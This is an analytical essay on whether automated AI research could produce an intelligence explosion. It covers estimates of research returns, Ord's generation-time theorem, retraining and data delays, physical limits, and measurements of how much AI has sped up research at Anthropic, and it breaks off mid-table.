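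These figures are strong evidence that β is above 0, but they do not imply that r is below 1. Over the 43 years of the semiconductor data, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If research productivity fell 18-fold while growth stayed steady, research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. That gives an r of about 5, even though chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Davidson's estimates for computing hardware are similar, at about 7 historically and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though he thinks they may be somewhat too high.

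Chip progress did not explode, despite this high r, because people did most of the research. Doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of chip designers, so companies had to pay for more of them. If AI research were automated, progress in AI would itself increase the supply of research labour.

### Estimates for AI software

For AI, economists usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In this conventional model, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes it, if algorithms have improved faster than research effort grew, the returns to research outweighed its growing difficulty. Progress should then accelerate once better algorithms supply the research effort themselves.

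Eth and Davidson's main evidence is Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition from 2012 to 2022, which found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every nine months. Measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field gave a median estimate of 1.4 for r, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

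Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of 4. They call the assumptions behind this figure questionable.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with several published ones, including Davidson and Houlden's, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

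| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

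Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The table is also weaker evidence than six independent estimates would be, because half of its estimates come from computer vision.

The result depends heavily on the measure of progress used. Tadepalli uses the efficiency of running a finished model, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run. By a pooled estimate, this efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates, r, is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate for training, r would be 2.1, and with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for all software, it would be 2.7.

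The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of effort because it doesn't account for changes in their quality, the growing amount of compute behind each one or, more recently, the work that AI agents do. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing recent progress by the growth in human staff alone would therefore overstate r.

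Eth and Davidson first raised their estimates of r to a best guess of 1 to 4. They thought that improvements made after basic training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which an explosion driven only by software would lack. Both adjustments rest on judgement, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

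### When AI does only part of the research

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all the research and that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds the second assumption implausible. It would mean that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

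Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Software progress makes AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do and reduces the share of tasks that need people. Neither effect alone can sustain acceleration indefinitely. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that need people limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

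An explosion therefore requires both kinds of return to be above 1. The return for efficiency is the r of 1.07 in the table. For new tasks, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of their growth to software. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people did all the work at first, their share would fall to 40% after one doubling, 16% after two and 6% after three. These estimates give a return of 3.45 for new tasks, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.22.

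In this model, people always do some of the work, but progress can still accelerate forever if their share shrinks quickly enough. This partly answers the argument from Amdahl's law.

The estimate assumes, however, that longer tasks are harder for AI and that AI can do every task below a certain length. OpenAI's data cast doubt on this, since its agents' success rates ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the type of work. Choosing a research direction may also take an expert less time than writing the code for it but be harder to automate. If the last tasks left to humans are short but require unusual judgement, longer time horizons will not remove them at the rate Tadepalli calculates.

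Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not a probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out experiment compute. The more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

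Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, approach partial automation by asking how much research productivity rises when a company adopts a slightly better model. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

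They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and scores. The gain in research effort per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

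The actual productivity gain appears to be below the threshold. After a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points, its researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, in which case the true gain would be even lower.

But the comparison depends heavily on the return to research. If it were 1.8 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8.5%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. The gain per point is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be rising. Their calculation is therefore modest evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, and we can infer little from it about how close the loop was.

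A company could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a company's computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the computation needed for the same work by 45%. But the other process still needs its half, so total efficiency can never more than double, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Such spurts seem likely if AI is mainly good at problems where it can check the answers easily.

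The abilities AI needs to improve algorithms may also differ from those that matter in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in narrow skills such as programming and mathematics. AI could then improve very rapidly by one measure while its usefulness for most other work rose much more slowly.

### Several loops at once

AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, by helping to design better chips, and by bringing in revenue that pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these effects as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth accelerates if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

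Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration on their own can sustain it together. In a version of the model that Cunningham and colleagues present, the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1 for progress to accelerate. In an invented example, the software loop contributes 0.7, using revenue to buy chips for training and collect data contributes 0.2, and using revenue to buy chips for research contributes another 0.2. The total of 1.1 is enough for acceleration, although progress would fizzle out with the software loop alone.

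In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that tasks still done by people do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. The simulation assumes from the start that software research is fully automated, so it shows what might follow but does not estimate how soon companies could achieve that automation.

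Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone:

- about 50% for software;
- about 65% for better chip technology;
- about 80% for producing more chips.

The feedback loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest, because they depend on factories and data centres. Including them makes sustained acceleration more likely, but gives much less support to the claim that AI could soon improve by 100% a day, which still depends mainly on software.

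The same pattern appears in economists' models of the whole economy. In a review of this research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this rise, but might not be enough on its own.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. Their scenarios require growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, since rapid growth often stops much sooner. For example, a 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the projections Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion.

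One of Thorstad's targets is the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the idea that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that a relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average person determined whether they designed a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is only one data point, and that it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful.

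Thorstad does not think that replacing human researchers with AI would solve the problem of discoveries getting harder. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A better angler may catch more, but the remaining fish are still harder to catch. He argues that even small increases in difficulty add up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

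Jones's equation already includes this compounding. When r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last. After a trillionfold gain, a doubling takes 10 billion times as much research as the first one did. But AI labour has also grown a trillionfold, so the doublings come 100 times as fast. Increasing difficulty therefore does not rule out an explosion, as long as β stays below λ.

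Thorstad's objection is stronger on how long that would remain true. The record for image recognition covers about 13 doublings of efficiency, and the trillionfold gain would take 40. This record is much better evidence than Chalmers's single comparison, but the trend would have to continue for three times as many doublings as researchers have observed, and under different conditions. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but argue that we have no particular reason to expect those limits just above human ability. Their argument makes some further acceleration plausible, but it is not evidence for a trillionfold gain.

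Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The gains look linear partly because of the choice of scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. The models of AI research also avoid the problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence, because twice as many AI researchers can do more research even if none of them is more intelligent.

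However, this reply means the model can support only the claim that research would speed up. A model of efficiency cannot show that the result would be a machine far more intelligent than any person. That requires a separate argument about what the extra research would discover.

AI companies could test Thorstad's main point directly by estimating r separately for each of the past several years, using the same tasks and counting the work of AI agents as well as people. A steady r of 1.5 would make his objection less convincing. If r had fallen from 1.5 to 1.1 over the past ten doublings, it would be hard to believe it could stay above 1 for another 40.

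## How long one round takes and where improvement ends

The growth equations so far assume that every improvement takes effect immediately, so a 1% gain in software efficiency instantly adds 1% more AI labour to the search for the next gain. In a real company, the old system keeps doing the research until someone has built the improved system, tested it and given it the work.

Suppose an AI discovers enough each day to make itself 1% better, but the company needs 90 days to turn those discoveries into a new model. The AI doing the research stays the same during those 90 days, so the gains add up without compounding. The new model is 1.9 times as good as the old one, whereas daily compounding would have made it 2.4 times as good. After four such rounds, or about a year, the latest model is 13 times as good as the first, instead of 36 times.

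At 100% a day, adding up 90 days of gains makes the new model 91 times as good, while doubling every day makes it about 10²⁷ times as good. Assuming that gains compound daily is therefore a strong assumption in itself. To keep improving by 100% a day, a company would have to hand its research to a better system about once a day, or get an enormous gain from each round if rounds took longer.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of self-improvement takes, borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He considers it a neglected part of the argument about intelligence explosions.

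### Fast loops and slow loops

The generation time depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for inventing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips. The table adds rough durations for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and chip design.

| What AI improves | Time for one round | What stays the same |
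|---|---|---|
| An agent's tools and instructions | Seconds to hours | The model and the chips |
| A model's parameters, by fine-tuning | Hours to weeks | The pretrained model and the chips |
| Pretraining, for a new model | Months | The chips |
| Chip designs | Years | The chip-making machines |
| Chip-making machines | Decades | – |

Some self-improvement loops already complete a round in less than a day. Weco's self-improving agent averaged one round about every two hours, but its gains plateaued. Ord expects fast loops in general to plateau. He thinks an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own tools may make some progress but is very unlikely to take off while the underlying model stays the same.

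The slower loops have more room to improve because they change more of the system. Sustaining improvement of 100% a day would require a loop that is both fast and far from its limits, and no loop in the table is clearly both.

Liu and colleagues point out that a larger gain in one generation of AI does not necessarily make the next round shorter, and that each new system may take more resources to check than the last.

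### Ord's singularity theorem

Any feedback loop with a delay grows in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl of feedback gets louder in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, and a smooth equation describes them well enough, but the steps in AI research can last months.

Ord therefore replaces the smooth growth equation with one that counts rounds:

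Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Aₙ is the level of AI after n rounds, and f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next round. Suppose every round takes 90 days. By day 900, the loop has completed ten rounds. Each added a finite amount, so the level is still finite, however fast the gains grow. For example, if the level starts at 10 and every round squares it, the level after ten rounds is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros.

The same reasoning applies if rounds get shorter but always take at least some minimum time, such as a week. The loop then can't grow faster than one whose rounds all take exactly a week, and that loop reaches only a finite level by any given date.

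Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total length stays finite. As with the doubling times earlier, rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on shrink too slowly, while rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on all fit into two years.

Writing Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for its gain, Ord's theorem states that growth is singular if and only if

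- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition;
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

Doing very well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, every round multiplies the level A by 2ᴬ, an extremely fast rise, but growth is not singular because round n takes 1/n units of time. In another, round n adds only 1/n to the level but takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ units of time. If the first round takes a day, the level reaches infinity in about 101 days.

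Generation time differs from doubling time, the more familiar measure. A loop that doubles its level in a one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in a two-second round, but its generation time is half as long. If rounds always take 90 days but each brings a much larger gain than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Anyone who looked only at the doubling time might then expect a singularity, which cannot happen while each round takes 90 days.

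The theorem does not rule out growth rates of 100% or 1000% a day, because they are finite. But it undermines the smooth curves that make those rates look easy to reach. With the exponent p at 2, the growth rate rose from 100% to 1000% a day in less than 22 hours. A loop whose rounds take even a day could not follow that curve.

### Solomonoff's doublings

The simplest case of shrinking rounds comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in 1985. In Ord's version, computers double in speed every two years as long as researchers keep working on them. Once AI does this research, faster computers also make the researchers faster. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

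The original model is less tidy, because it includes money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once there is an equally large community of artificial ones. He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, both human and artificial, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The constant A, which does not stand for the level of AI here, sets the four-year halving. More researchers make computing cheaper, so each dollar spent on AI researchers buys more of them.

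In Solomonoff's equations, research capacity becomes infinite in less than five years if a year's spending at the starting prices buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, more than 21. Solomonoff thought the middle case realistic and expected it to start about forty years later, around 2025. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and instead predicted that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years.

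He also wrote that the argument's weak point was its reliance on new inventions. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and transistors with integrated circuits, and nobody could be sure that further inventions would follow. Manufacturing time is another problem, because in the two-year version the eighth doubling would have to take less than six days, including the production of the faster computers.

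The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out how fast the rounds would have to shrink for the loop to reach infinity in finite time. According to Ord, he found that it does if the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. Equations for continuous growth are just as sensitive to small changes. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that growth at the rate x(1 + log x) stays finite on every date, while growth at the rate x(1 + log x)² reaches infinity in finite time.

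### A loop that cannot go below seven days

Ord thinks it very unlikely that any loop important to AI research could get arbitrarily close to zero time per round. To see the effect of a minimum time, suppose the first round takes 90 days, each later round is 20% shorter until rounds reach a minimum of seven days, and every round doubles AI's capability.

| Round | Length | Ends on day | Capability by then | Growth per day during the round |
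|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 90 | 2 times the start | 0.8% |
| 4 | 46 days | 266 | 16 times | 1.5% |
| 8 | 19 days | 374 | 256 times | 3.7% |
| 12 | 7.7 days | 419 | 4,096 times | 9.4% |
| 13 | 7 days | 426 | 8,192 times | 10.4% |
| 20 | 7 days | 475 | 1 million times | 10.4% |

For 14 months this looks like an intelligence explosion, with the growth rate starting near today's pace and rising twelvefold. Without the seven-day minimum per round, the rounds would total 450 days, and capability would be infinite by the end of them. With the minimum, capability on day 450 is about 65,000 times its starting level, and the growth rate has levelled off at about 10% a day.

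With seven-day rounds, each round would have to improve AI 128-fold to reach 100% a day, and about 19 million-fold to reach 1000% a day. If each round still only doubled capability, it would have to take one day to reach 100% a day and about seven hours to reach 1000%. Both rates therefore require either rounds much shorter than any that now produce a frontier model, or gains per round much larger than any so far.

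### Whether retraining blocks the loop

The best-studied delay is the time it takes to train a new model, which Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When he wrote, a frontier training run took about three months. If every generation needed a new run, training might seem to limit the speed of the whole loop.

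Davidson answers that better algorithms can also shorten training. If researchers make training twice as efficient, the company can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. He estimates, very roughly, that software has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. If training also has to become twice as fast, the company needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to shorten training. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% longer.

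Retraining slows the most extreme, sudden explosions far more than gradual ones. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of research without retraining, two doublings would be needed with it.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model that calculates the number of months until capability becomes infinite. It starts when AI takes over all the research, with algorithms improving about ten times as fast as when he wrote.

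| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run takes 30 days | With retraining, first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the last column, retraining doubles or triples the time, a much larger delay than 20%. The 20% estimate assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as research gradually sped up, while the last column describes a company that automates its research suddenly, when its training runs still take 100 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become shorter, or AI improves a great deal through changes that need no retraining, such as better tools and more efficient ways of running a finished model.

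In the spreadsheet, the company uses half of its computing power to continue training its existing model with better algorithms. This assumption favors the loop, because new architectures often require training a new model from scratch.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden later added retraining to a larger model and found that it hardly changed the results. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because they used the same rule, in which one extra doubling of software is always enough to halve the training time, with no minimum. Ord considers a similar idea from Eth and Davidson, that AI could keep making its own training faster, but he expects the training time to reach a limit, which would end the singular phase.

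Daily retraining would also use up efficiency gains that could otherwise make models more capable. Cutting a 100-day run to one day requires a 100-fold gain in efficiency. At sixfold a year, algorithmic progress would take more than two and a half years to produce that gain. Even if efficiency doubled every month, it would take more than six months.

### Whether a shortage of data adds a fixed delay

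New models also need data, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two ways this need could lengthen each round.

One limit on improvement is the quality of human examples. Companies have improved their data largely by collecting demonstrations of skills that people already have, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples than any that exist, which takes more thought and computing power.

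The other is a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, blog posts and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and the next AI may be worse at working with the new method than with the transformer. The company can have AI write the missing material, but that adds work to every round that introduces a new method.

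Forethought argues that both problems slow progress but don't stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose rounds take 100 days, then 50, then 25, and so on, for a total of 200 days. If each round takes 50% longer, the total rises to 300 days, which is still finite.

In Ord's theorem, much depends on whether the delay is proportional or fixed. If each round instead takes a fixed ten extra days, the rounds last 110, 60, 35 and 22.5 days, and eventually level off at just over ten. The total time then grows without limit, because the ten days act as a minimum generation time. AI-written tutorials are probably a proportional delay, since faster AI can write them faster. Waiting for the result of a physical experiment, or for a person to approve the next model, could easily be a fixed delay.

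### Where improvement could end

Even a loop with very short rounds would stop accelerating if it ran out of improvements to make. Ord lists several limits that could cause this. The loop could first be held back by weaknesses in the starting AI, which might, for example, struggle to manage a system as it grows larger and more complex. Later limits include gaps in the training data, especially for skills that people cannot easily put into words, and what neural networks and silicon chips can do. The final limit is what any algorithm could do with the available energy and matter.

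Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not reliably predict chaotic systems. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it produced such a reasoner, because it could stop far below that level, and two explosions could stop at different levels.

The loop can also fail while software is still improving. Cunningham and colleagues note that if there is a hard ceiling on what models can do, algorithms might keep getting more efficient without making AI any more capable.

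Davidson and Houlden compare AI with people to estimate how much AI software can still improve. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10²⁸ operations to train, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of about four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000). They allow a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

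Davidson and Houlden then consider how far human learning is from the best possible. People see very little data for the size of their brains, which could be worth a factor of 10 to 100,000. Only part of what they study is relevant to their work, and the teaching could be better. Brains also have slow connections and cannot copy what they have learned from one part to another. Multiplying all the factors gives 4 to 14 further orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden think this may count some gains twice, so they cut the top of the range to 10. This brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, an estimate they say involves a fair amount of guesswork.

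Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use a similar method for software and add estimates for hardware.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹³ |
| Chip technology, current approach | About 200-fold |
| Chip technology, near Landauer's limit | About 10⁶ in total |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | About 300,000-fold |
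| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | A further 10⁹ |

Landauer's limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, and it allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If an arithmetic operation needs ten erasures, a chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times as many as today. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better. The figure for chip production on Earth assumes that AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and that solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold.

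The hardware limits come from physics, but the software estimate depends on a guess about how much computation the first fully automated AI researcher will need for training. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume 10²⁹ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶. If a model of that size could do all the research, its training would already be much closer to human efficiency, and the remaining room for software improvement would be a thousand times smaller on their figures and a hundred times smaller on Davidson and Houlden's.

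Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At that pace, the estimated gain of 10¹³ would take 32 years. It spans more than four times as many orders of magnitude as the gain recorded so far, and that record doesn't indicate where the limit is.

A distant ceiling can slow progress long before AI reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the returns to research, r, fall by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reach zero at the ceiling. They start with an r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away. Once training is about 70 times as efficient as at the start, r falls to 1 and progress stops accelerating.

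In Jones's equation with λ at 1, if r starts at 1.2 and declines steadily, a growth rate that starts at 1% a day peaks at about 1.5%. If r stayed at 1.2, the rate would eventually pass 100% a day. If r starts at 2.4 and declines, the rate peaks at roughly 250% a day, before allowing for the length of each round. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the steady decline is an assumption. Returns might collapse much earlier for lack of large experiments, or stay high until software is almost at its limit.

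### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines the limits on the length of a round and on the level of AI into a sequence of phases, assuming that each round improves AI by a constant factor. The last column applies his phases to the seven-day example.

| Phase | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Human-speed exponential | People do the research and growth is steady | About 0.8% a day |
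| 1. Acceleration | AI takes over and rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises | From 0.8% to 10% a day in 14 months |
| 2. Machine-speed exponential | Rounds cannot get any shorter, so the growth rate stops rising | About 10% a day |
| 3. Plateau | AI approaches a ceiling and growth slows | Growth falls towards zero |

The models of super-exponential growth could describe the acceleration well and still be wrong about what comes after it. Progress might not feel slower when the acceleration ended, since AI would be improving faster than ever before, but the generation time would stop falling. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

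The machine-speed phase might be short. If capability in the example means training efficiency, and software can improve by six orders of magnitude in total, seven-day doublings would use up the remaining room in eight weeks. With 16 orders of magnitude, this would take about nine and a half months. Growth would probably slow well before that limit, with each round bringing less than a doubling, so the whole curve would be S-shaped.

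## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and guesses that AI assistance caused most of the change. This would be an early part of the acceleration in Ord's sequence of phases. Other figures for Anthropic are much larger. Its engineers produce dozens of times as much code as in 2024, and some of its staff think AI makes them 12 times as productive.

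These figures measure different things. Suppose a research project takes four hours of coding and four hours of everything else, and an AI agent makes the coding four times as fast. The project then takes five hours instead of eight, so the researcher does 1.6 times as much research in the same time. Progress also depends on chips for experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with γ at 0.45, 1.6 times the labour makes research on algorithms 1.3 times as fast. If only half of the improvement in models comes from that research and the rest from larger training runs, the models improve 1.15 times as fast.

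| Measure | Gain in the example |
|---|---|
| Code written, if the researcher still codes for half the day | 4 times |
| Speed on coding tasks | 4 times |
| Labour uplift | 1.6 times |
| Pace of capability gains | 1.15 times |

### Code written

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's software stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says it began rising in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting lines to copy and paste. It rose faster in 2026, as models worked by themselves for longer. The amount merged per engineer was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

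According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The jump from 8 to 45 times in one quarter is so large that the two figures may be based on different ways of counting code.

Anthropic called even the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how large the real gain was, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. The simplest version is

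U = M^β

where M is the increase in code output, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI, and U is the labour uplift. If they spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8.

This result hardly depends on how well coding substitutes for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers move their time to other tasks, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much. If it substitutes well, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output. The two effects nearly cancel when output rises about sevenfold, but not when it rises 45 times, where Kwa's equations give a much wider range.

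| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Uplift if code output rises 8-fold | Uplift if it rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |

So the larger figure is less informative than the smaller one, even if every line of code is as useful as before. Kwa gives several reasons to think each line is now less useful. One is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an early-2025 experiment, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.8, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift in a more cautious version of the model falls to about 2.

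People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues have used it to draw a map of all the tasks in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Some may also enjoy coding more than they used to. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents in the second quarter, and more if AI also helped with other work.

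### How well people judge their own speed

In its early-2025 experiment, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for, then recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date because the models were far weaker than today's. The developers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

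METR has not been able to check those estimates in the same way since. Kwa writes that developers became so unwilling to work without AI that METR could no longer run such a trial. Their reluctance suggests that AI had become useful to them, but it doesn't show how useful.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Value can rise less than speed because someone may make a chart only because it now takes five minutes instead of an hour. Finished work may also not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

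The respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time of the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the comparison is a reason to also discount the respondents' figure of 2 for March 2026.

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI made them 4 times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would do just as well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Greenblatt thought an uplift that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, from the same spring, put the speed-up for engineering alone at 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few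 months later.

Anthropic relied on a smaller staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

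### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast the models improved, not how productive people felt. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

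The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
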